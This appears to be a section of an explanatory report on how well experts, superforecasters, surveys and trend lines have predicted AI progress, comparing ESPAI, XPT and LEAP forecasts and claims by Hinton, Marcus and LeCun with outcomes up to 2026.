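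Scientists asked whether an article is accurate judge it by what they wish they had said. They may blame a journalist for their own careless remark or overlook an exaggeration that flatters them. Comparing articles with the original research avoids this problem. *The Association Between Exaggeration in Health Related Science News and Academic Press Releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) does this for 462 press releases from 20 British universities and the news stories based on them.

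One study found that 33% of the press releases it examined made a stronger claim about cause and effect than the research paper supported. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. This comparison can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because some topics may lead both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. But it gives reason to consider the role of universities and companies, as well as newspapers, when a claim is exaggerated.

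Gomes had made the same point to Jordan in the interview. When Jordan said the media sometimes goes beyond what researchers have achieved, Gomes objected that academics are often desperate for coverage. "Yes, it's a partnership," Jordan replied. The partnership is probably closer in AI than in most sciences, since the companies that build the largest models also announce what those models can do, often before outsiders can test them.

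### Checks, corrections and typical errors by channel

The table roughly compares the channels, based on these cases. Each entry under "typical error" rests on only a few examples, so the table is more useful as a list of things to check than as a ranking.

| Channel | Who checks before publication | Speed of correction | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | Editors, and sometimes the expert, who may not see the headline | Jordan replied within three weeks, but the magazine kept its title | The headline or first paragraph is stronger than the article |
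| Broadcast interview | Producers, who may not know the source | Often slow, because viewers can't easily reply | The speaker rounds a figure and drops its conditions |
| Institute's own report | The authors and their colleagues | Fast once readers object and the institute edits the file | The authors simplify an unusual question |
| Paper posted before peer review | The authors | They can post a new version at any time | One number stands in for several versions of a question |
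| Peer-reviewed paper | Reviewers and journal editors | Usually slow, through a formal notice | The results are old when they appear |
| AMA or blog post | Usually only the writer | Readers can reply within minutes | The writer leaves things out or misjudges someone else's work |
| Social media post | Usually only the writer | Hours or days, though a deleted post leaves no correction behind | A qualification disappears when someone shares the claim |

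## How expert forecasts and claimed limits have turned out

Sarma and colleagues say the shortage of resolved forecasts is one of the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. But AI researchers have been giving dates for narrower tasks since 2016, and many of those dates have passed. In 2016 they predicted the overall pace of progress fairly accurately, but they expected too much of robots and some game-playing programs and far too little of programs that do mathematics.

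### Task forecasts since 2016

In the first ESPAI round, AI Impacts asked when each of 32 tasks would become feasible. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the combined forecast gave 20 of them at least an even chance within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored these forecasts after six and a half years. A task counted as feasible if a laboratory could do it within a year, so he compared what researchers had expected after five and a half years with the results one year later. He estimated that researchers had expected about 9 successes. He judged that there had been 10, but thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

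Levermore also calculated a Brier score, on which lower is better. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if they had put every date 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had put every date 1.5 times closer. When he shuffled the forecasts randomly among the tasks, the score rose to 0.31, which suggests that the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first.

The score is less impressive beside a simple alternative. Suppose that a forecaster in 2016 knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave each a 28% chance, or nine in 32. With ten successes and 22 failures, the score would have been

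S = [10 × (1 − 0.28)² + 22 × 0.28²] / 32 ≈ 0.22

so knowing which tasks were harder gained the researchers very little. Levermore's method was hard on them, however, because he rounded their probabilities down. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted this as 10% after five and a half years.

Levermore's verdicts also involve judgement. He decided that no program could yet beat professional testers at all Atari games, but *Atari early* argues that a well-funded laboratory could probably have built one well before the 2016 respondents expected. They had given this only a 10% chance of happening by 2021. He also decided, three months after ChatGPT appeared, that AI could not yet write the high-school essay. Changing both verdicts would raise his count of milestones met from ten to twelve.

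The table compares ten forecasts from the surveys with what had happened by autumn 2026.

| Task | Year for an even chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of the game Angry Birds better than the best people | 2019 (2016 survey) | Late: Levermore found no success by early 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 (2016 survey) | On time: the program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 |
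| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 (2016 survey) | Late: by 2025 robots could fold clothes, but slowly |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2022 (2016 survey) | Contested: AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but it had more than the video |
| Write simple, readable Python code | 2024 (2016 survey) | Early: OpenAI's Codex could do it in 2021 |
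| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 (2016 survey) | Early: GPT-4 could do it in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 (2016 survey) | About 25 years early |
| Prove new theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2059 (2016 survey), 2045 (2023 survey) | Contested, but far ahead of both dates if recent claims hold |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2049 (2016 survey), about 2030 (2023 survey) | No known case |
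| Build a payment website from scratch | By 2028 (2023 survey) | Probably early: coding agents could do this kind of work by 2025 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the dates for 2016. The payment website example comes from Grace and colleagues, and the later date for a bestseller comes from AI Impacts, which notes that the expected wait for a bestseller fell by more than half between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

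By a rough count, twelve of the 20 tasks that researchers thought would probably be feasible by mid-2026 can now be done, or very probably can. Most of these involve language, code or recognising images. Of the other eight, which are doubtful, six involve games with special conditions, such as learning to play Atari in 20 minutes, or physical objects, such as assembling any Lego set. Levermore also found in 2023 that progress on text and code was ahead of the forecasts, while progress on games and robots was behind.

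The games that took longer than forecast are weak evidence of a limit. The leading laboratories mostly moved from games to language after 2019, and if nobody tried to build a program, its absence doesn't show that it was infeasible. Laundry is a better test because several well-funded companies have worked on household robots.

The largest error was about mathematics. Grace and colleagues point out that their 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. They also note that a report in April 2024 listed competition mathematics among the subjects in which AI trailed people, three months before DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

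In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam mathematics exam, on which the best student scored 90. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that AI had solved an Erdős problem more or less on its own, three months after OpenAI falsely claimed that AI had solved ten such problems. Companies have since announced much bigger results, which mathematicians need time to check.

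Researchers probably went wrong by ranking tasks by how hard people find them. Developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts at mathematical problems because a computer can check many proofs and numerical answers, but it can't check the quality of a novel in the same way.

### What the 2022 survey adds

The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, thought that the 2016 forecasts, which Grace collected from 352 experts, looked accurate but the 2022 ones did not. In the 2022 survey, researchers often gave future dates for things that AI could already do.

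The survey method partly explains why some tasks had forecast dates in the future after programs had already done them, because the fitted curves start on the day of the survey. Poker still had a future date in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, though Pluribus had beaten professionals in 2019. But the method doesn't explain why the forecasts were several years away. Some respondents must have thought the existing programs didn't count, or been unaware of them. AI Impacts assigned the tasks at random, and a specialist in one branch of AI may not follow results in another.

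### Forecasts made a month before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 lets readers compare experts directly with superforecasters. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes how 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters, spent four months making forecasts and arguing about them in four stages. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made others more accurate. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

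In September 2025 the institute checked the questions that had come due. Three were about the best score on an AI benchmark by mid-2025, and a fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What happened by mid-2025 | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
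|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH (competition problems for school students) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The best score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The superforecasters' median year for the Olympiad medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. The same improvements in language models raised all four results, so anyone who missed one was likely to miss the others. Multiplying the probabilities in each column would therefore misleadingly suggest that something almost impossible had happened.

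The superforecasters had a good record on politics, but they predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts did. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened before, and in October 2022 there were few examples of progress this fast. The experts perhaps did better because some of them knew what the next models could do. Across all the tournament's topics, which also included climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate.

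The institute also found no clear link between how accurately people forecast short-term progress and how dangerous they thought AI was. This makes it harder to settle the argument about risk by trusting whoever best forecast the benchmark results.

### The first results for newer forecasts

LEAP's questions have had less time to resolve. One is nearly settled, which was about the length of the longest software task that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3, and a model had passed the three-hour mark before the survey closed.

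The public's figure therefore lasted only weeks. At the seven-month doubling that the experts' forecast implied, the time needed to get from 3 hours to 3.4 is

7 × log₂(3.4 / 3) ≈ 1.3 months

so 3.4 hours will almost certainly turn out too low. Part of the error came from the organisers' starting point of 1.5 hours, which was out of date by the time many people answered. Experts knew a good deal about the trend, but they were extrapolating from a number that had already doubled.

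Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in an open online survey, taken before 2025 began, were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Their median date for machines better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks a year ahead may not extend to that longer-range forecast.

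Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate for 2025. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Much of their disagreement is about what follows from better benchmark scores, which one year of scores doesn't test.

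### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions were no different from other people's. Readers often overstate this finding as a claim that experts always say 20 years.

ESPAI offers a test, because AI Impacts has asked about HLMI in much the same way four times. If D is the number of years until an even chance of HLMI, the forecast year at time t is

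Y(t) = t + D(t)

D, the number of years until the predicted date, falls by one each year if researchers keep to the same date, but if D stays the same, the date moves a year later every year.

| Round | D, in years | Average yearly change in D since the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | |
| 2022 | 37 | −1.3 |
| 2023 | 24 | −10 |
| 2024 | 18 | −5 |

The claim that the forecast date always stays 15 to 25 years away fails for this series. The first two distances are well outside that range, and the distance has shrunk much faster than one year per year. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers kept roughly the same date, so it drew closer as time passed. After ChatGPT, they also moved the date earlier.

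The two most recent distances fall within Armstrong and Sotala's range. If researchers in 2030 still say "about 18 years", the claim will look much stronger than it does now. Habit may also affect the answers. Levermore quotes AI Impacts' finding that in 2016, respondents asked to name the year for an even chance gave a median answer 40 years away. In 2023, the median for the same format was 20 years. Both are round numbers, and people may choose them because they sound like "a long time" or "within my career".

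Armstrong and Sotala collected predictions that people had chosen to make in public, while AI Impacts surveys researchers who may never have thought about when human-level AI will arrive. The first group may well include more people who expect it in their lifetimes.

### Named predictions that have come due

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a Toronto audience that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or possibly ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. The Mayo Clinic, one of the largest US hospital groups, employed about 55% more radiologists than in 2016, although it used many AI tools. Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

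His original advice was about training radiologists, who do more than read images. They also decide which scans a patient needs, explain results to other doctors and carry out some procedures. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare such predictions to the inventor of the typewriter announcing the end of writers and journalists. The comparison fits radiology well, since demand for scans has so far risen as reading has become faster, but it doesn't show that the same will happen in every profession.

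Self-driving cars also came later than their developers hoped. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his 11-year-old son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and his team was determined that he wouldn't need one. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. In 2016 ESPAI's respondents gave truck driving an even chance of being fully automatable by 2027. The American company Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but this is still far from covering the whole occupation.

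Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2022 that the world was still waiting for self-driving cars. They argued that the cars meet an endless variety of rare situations on the road, so the last tenth of the work takes nine-tenths of the effort. This explains the delay well. But by 2025 Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week, so anyone who had concluded from the delay that deep learning could never handle city traffic was also wrong.

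Critics of deep learning also have a mixed record. Of the ten weaknesses that Gary Marcus listed in 2018, models first overcame the one about new words. In OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, the model was given one-sentence definitions of made-up words and used the words sensibly in new sentences. Nested clauses stopped being a serious problem at about the same time. His complaints that networks are hard to inspect, easy to fool and hard to build reliable systems with still hold to a considerable degree. In 2023 an amateur Go player won 14 of 15 games against a program far stronger than any human champion, using a strategy that another program had found.

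In 2022 Marcus also offered Elon Musk a bet that AI would be able to do fewer than three of five tasks by the end of 2029.

| Task in Marcus's bet | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain what is going on | Mostly possible |
| Read a novel and answer questions about plot and character | Mostly possible |
| Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Not shown |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | Contested, since few programs of that length are free of bugs |
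| Turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Possible for many proofs |

Marcus could lose his bet three years before its deadline, depending on how strictly a judge reads words such as "reliably". The kitchen task resembles the laundry task in the ESPAI list, and it is the task in the bet that a language model alone can do least about.

In January 2022, Yann LeCun made the unusually precise claim that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it. He said this was obvious to people but that no text explains it. ChatGPT answered the question correctly within a year or so. By then LeCun's example was itself text on the internet, so the model could have learned the answer from it. But models also answer variations of the question, so at the very least he chose a bad example of what text can't teach.

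His argument that errors accumulate with every token is easier to measure. Suppose that a long task takes 200,000 tokens and the model succeeds half of the time. Under his formula

(1 − e)^200,000 = 0.5

which gives an e of about 0.0000035, or one fatal error in roughly 290,000 tokens. Models must therefore correct nearly all of their mistakes.

The formula also makes a prediction about reliability. If errors came at a steady rate, the length of task that a model completes with 80% success would be

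ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

of the length that it completes with 50% success. For Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% figure of nearly five hours, that would be about an hour and a half. METR estimated 27 minutes. The model evidently manages some long tasks and fails at some short ones, so its failures depend on more than the number of tokens. LeCun was wrong that long answers were out of reach, but users still can't count on a model for everything it can sometimes do.

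### Cremer's five questions in 2026

Of the five questions that divided Cremer's experts, deep learning has made the clearest progress on planning. The evidence on abstraction and generalisation is contested, and the questions about causal models and learning in the real world remain open.

The pessimists in Cremer's study doubted that larger networks would learn to plan. By 2025 agents were completing software tasks that take a person several hours, which can't be done by choosing one step at a time without regard to the goal. Cremer had asked for tests that distinguish planning from rules of thumb, and by 2024 there was one. Researchers at Arizona State University gave an early version of OpenAI's o1 puzzles about stacking blocks, then the same puzzles disguised by replacing the words with unrelated ones. It solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones. Earlier language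 models had solved almost none of the disguised puzzles, so o1 was planning to some extent, but familiar words still helped it a great deal.

Neural networks can now plan, at least in software, but optimists and pessimists still dispute who predicted it. The pessimists can fairly say that scale alone didn't produce this ability, because developers added trial-and-error training. The optimists can answer that nobody wrote planning rules into the networks.

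Abstraction looked like less of a weakness after OpenAI's o3 solved most of Chollet's grid puzzles and GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version in which players discover the rules by acting. But a correct grid doesn't show which rule the model used. In October 2025, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues asked models to state their rules for a simpler set of puzzles. The best models matched people's accuracy when given the grids as text, but relied more often than people did on surface features, such as the numbers that stood for colours. Their accuracy fell sharply when the grids were given as pictures. Scores alone therefore overstate how much these models reason about the puzzles as people do.

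The evidence on generalisation differs between tests and use in the same way. The 2025 Olympiad problems were new, so the models can't have memorised the answers. FrontierMath's problems are mostly unpublished, so its scores are also evidence that models can generalise. The best models solved under 2% of the problems when Epoch AI released the test in November 2024, and OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 a month later. OpenAI had paid for the collection and could see most of the problems, which it disclosed only after announcing o3's score, so that score deserves some caution. Scores have since risen so far that the median LEAP forecast of 75% by 2030 now looks much too low.

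Sarma and colleagues report that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, and that researchers have found test questions from widely used benchmarks in training data. Astra's much higher score on ARC-AGI-3 with software designed around it measures the performance of the whole system, not the network alone.

A 2025 trial by METR compared expert forecasts with results from real work rather than a benchmark. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. Machine learning specialists had predicted that the tools would save 38% of the time, and economists had predicted 39%. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, though they believed afterwards that they had been 20% faster. Both groups of experts were judging the early-2025 tools used in the trial,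 and both wrongly predicted a speedup. METR's later work suggests that newer tools probably do save time.

On causal models, a study published in July 2025 comes close to Andrew Gordon Wilson's example of GPS and general relativity. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets until it predicted their positions very accurately. They then trained it further to output the forces on the planets and looked for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law says that the force between two masses is

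F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

but the formulas that fitted the network's answers were nonsense and changed from one sample to another. The network had learned to continue the orbits without learning what produces them. This was a small network trained for one purpose, so it says little about what a large reasoning model can do with the same data. Astra's written notes on the hidden rules of ARC-AGI-3 are evidence that such models can build explicit models of simple worlds. Researchers in 2023 gave the task of finding the equations of a virtual world an even chance only by 2035.

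Learning by intervention has worked very well where trials are quick and safe. In artificial environments, a reasoning model can attempt a million problems and have each answer checked, and an agent can run a program and read the error message. Progress has been slower where a trial takes minutes and can break something, as the laundry forecast shows. Andrej Karpathy's complaint that a model doesn't keep learning from its users is also still largely true of products in 2026.

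### Experts compared with trend lines and forecasting platforms

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, which found that experts did worse than crude extrapolation. But it argues that technology is more regular than politics, since measures such as the price of solar panels have followed smooth curves for decades, and that experts could use these curves in their forecasts.

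Curves help only if the forecaster picks the right stretch of them. In March 2025 METR estimated that the best model could complete one-hour tasks half of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 came out about nine months later. If the length doubles every d months, a trend line gives

T = 1 hour × 2^(9/d)

T is 2.4 hours using the seven-month doubling time that METR found for the whole period since 2019. Using the four-month doubling time that fitted the most recent models, it is 4.8 hours, almost exactly what METR later measured. Both trend lines came from the same data, and choosing between them in March 2025 required the kind of judgement that extrapolating a trend is supposed to avoid.

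Some results don't follow a trend that can be extrapolated. Extrapolation would have missed o3's sudden success on Chollet's original puzzles, and most experts didn't predict it either.

Forecasting platforms have made large errors too. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI benchmark scores. They expected the best model to solve 12.7% of the MATH problems by June 2022, but it solved 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%. By 2025 the open survey's benchmark forecasts were about right. Forecasters had probably learned from the earlier surprises, although one good year could also be luck.

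Alexander thinks Metaculus has some predictive power, but finds its forecasts volatile and perhaps too quick to react to single events. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for AGI under Metaculus's definitions has shrunk from about 50 years to about five. Surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues consider this shared shift stronger evidence than a shift in any one of them. But the same few products caused much of the movement, so these forecasts are less independent than they seem.

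In the 2022 tournament, experts forecast AI benchmark results more accurately than superforecasters did, but nobody has shown that experts do better than a well-chosen trend line. LEAP's organisers could test this with little extra work by recording a simple extrapolation beside each of the panel's numerical forecasts and scoring both once the result is known.
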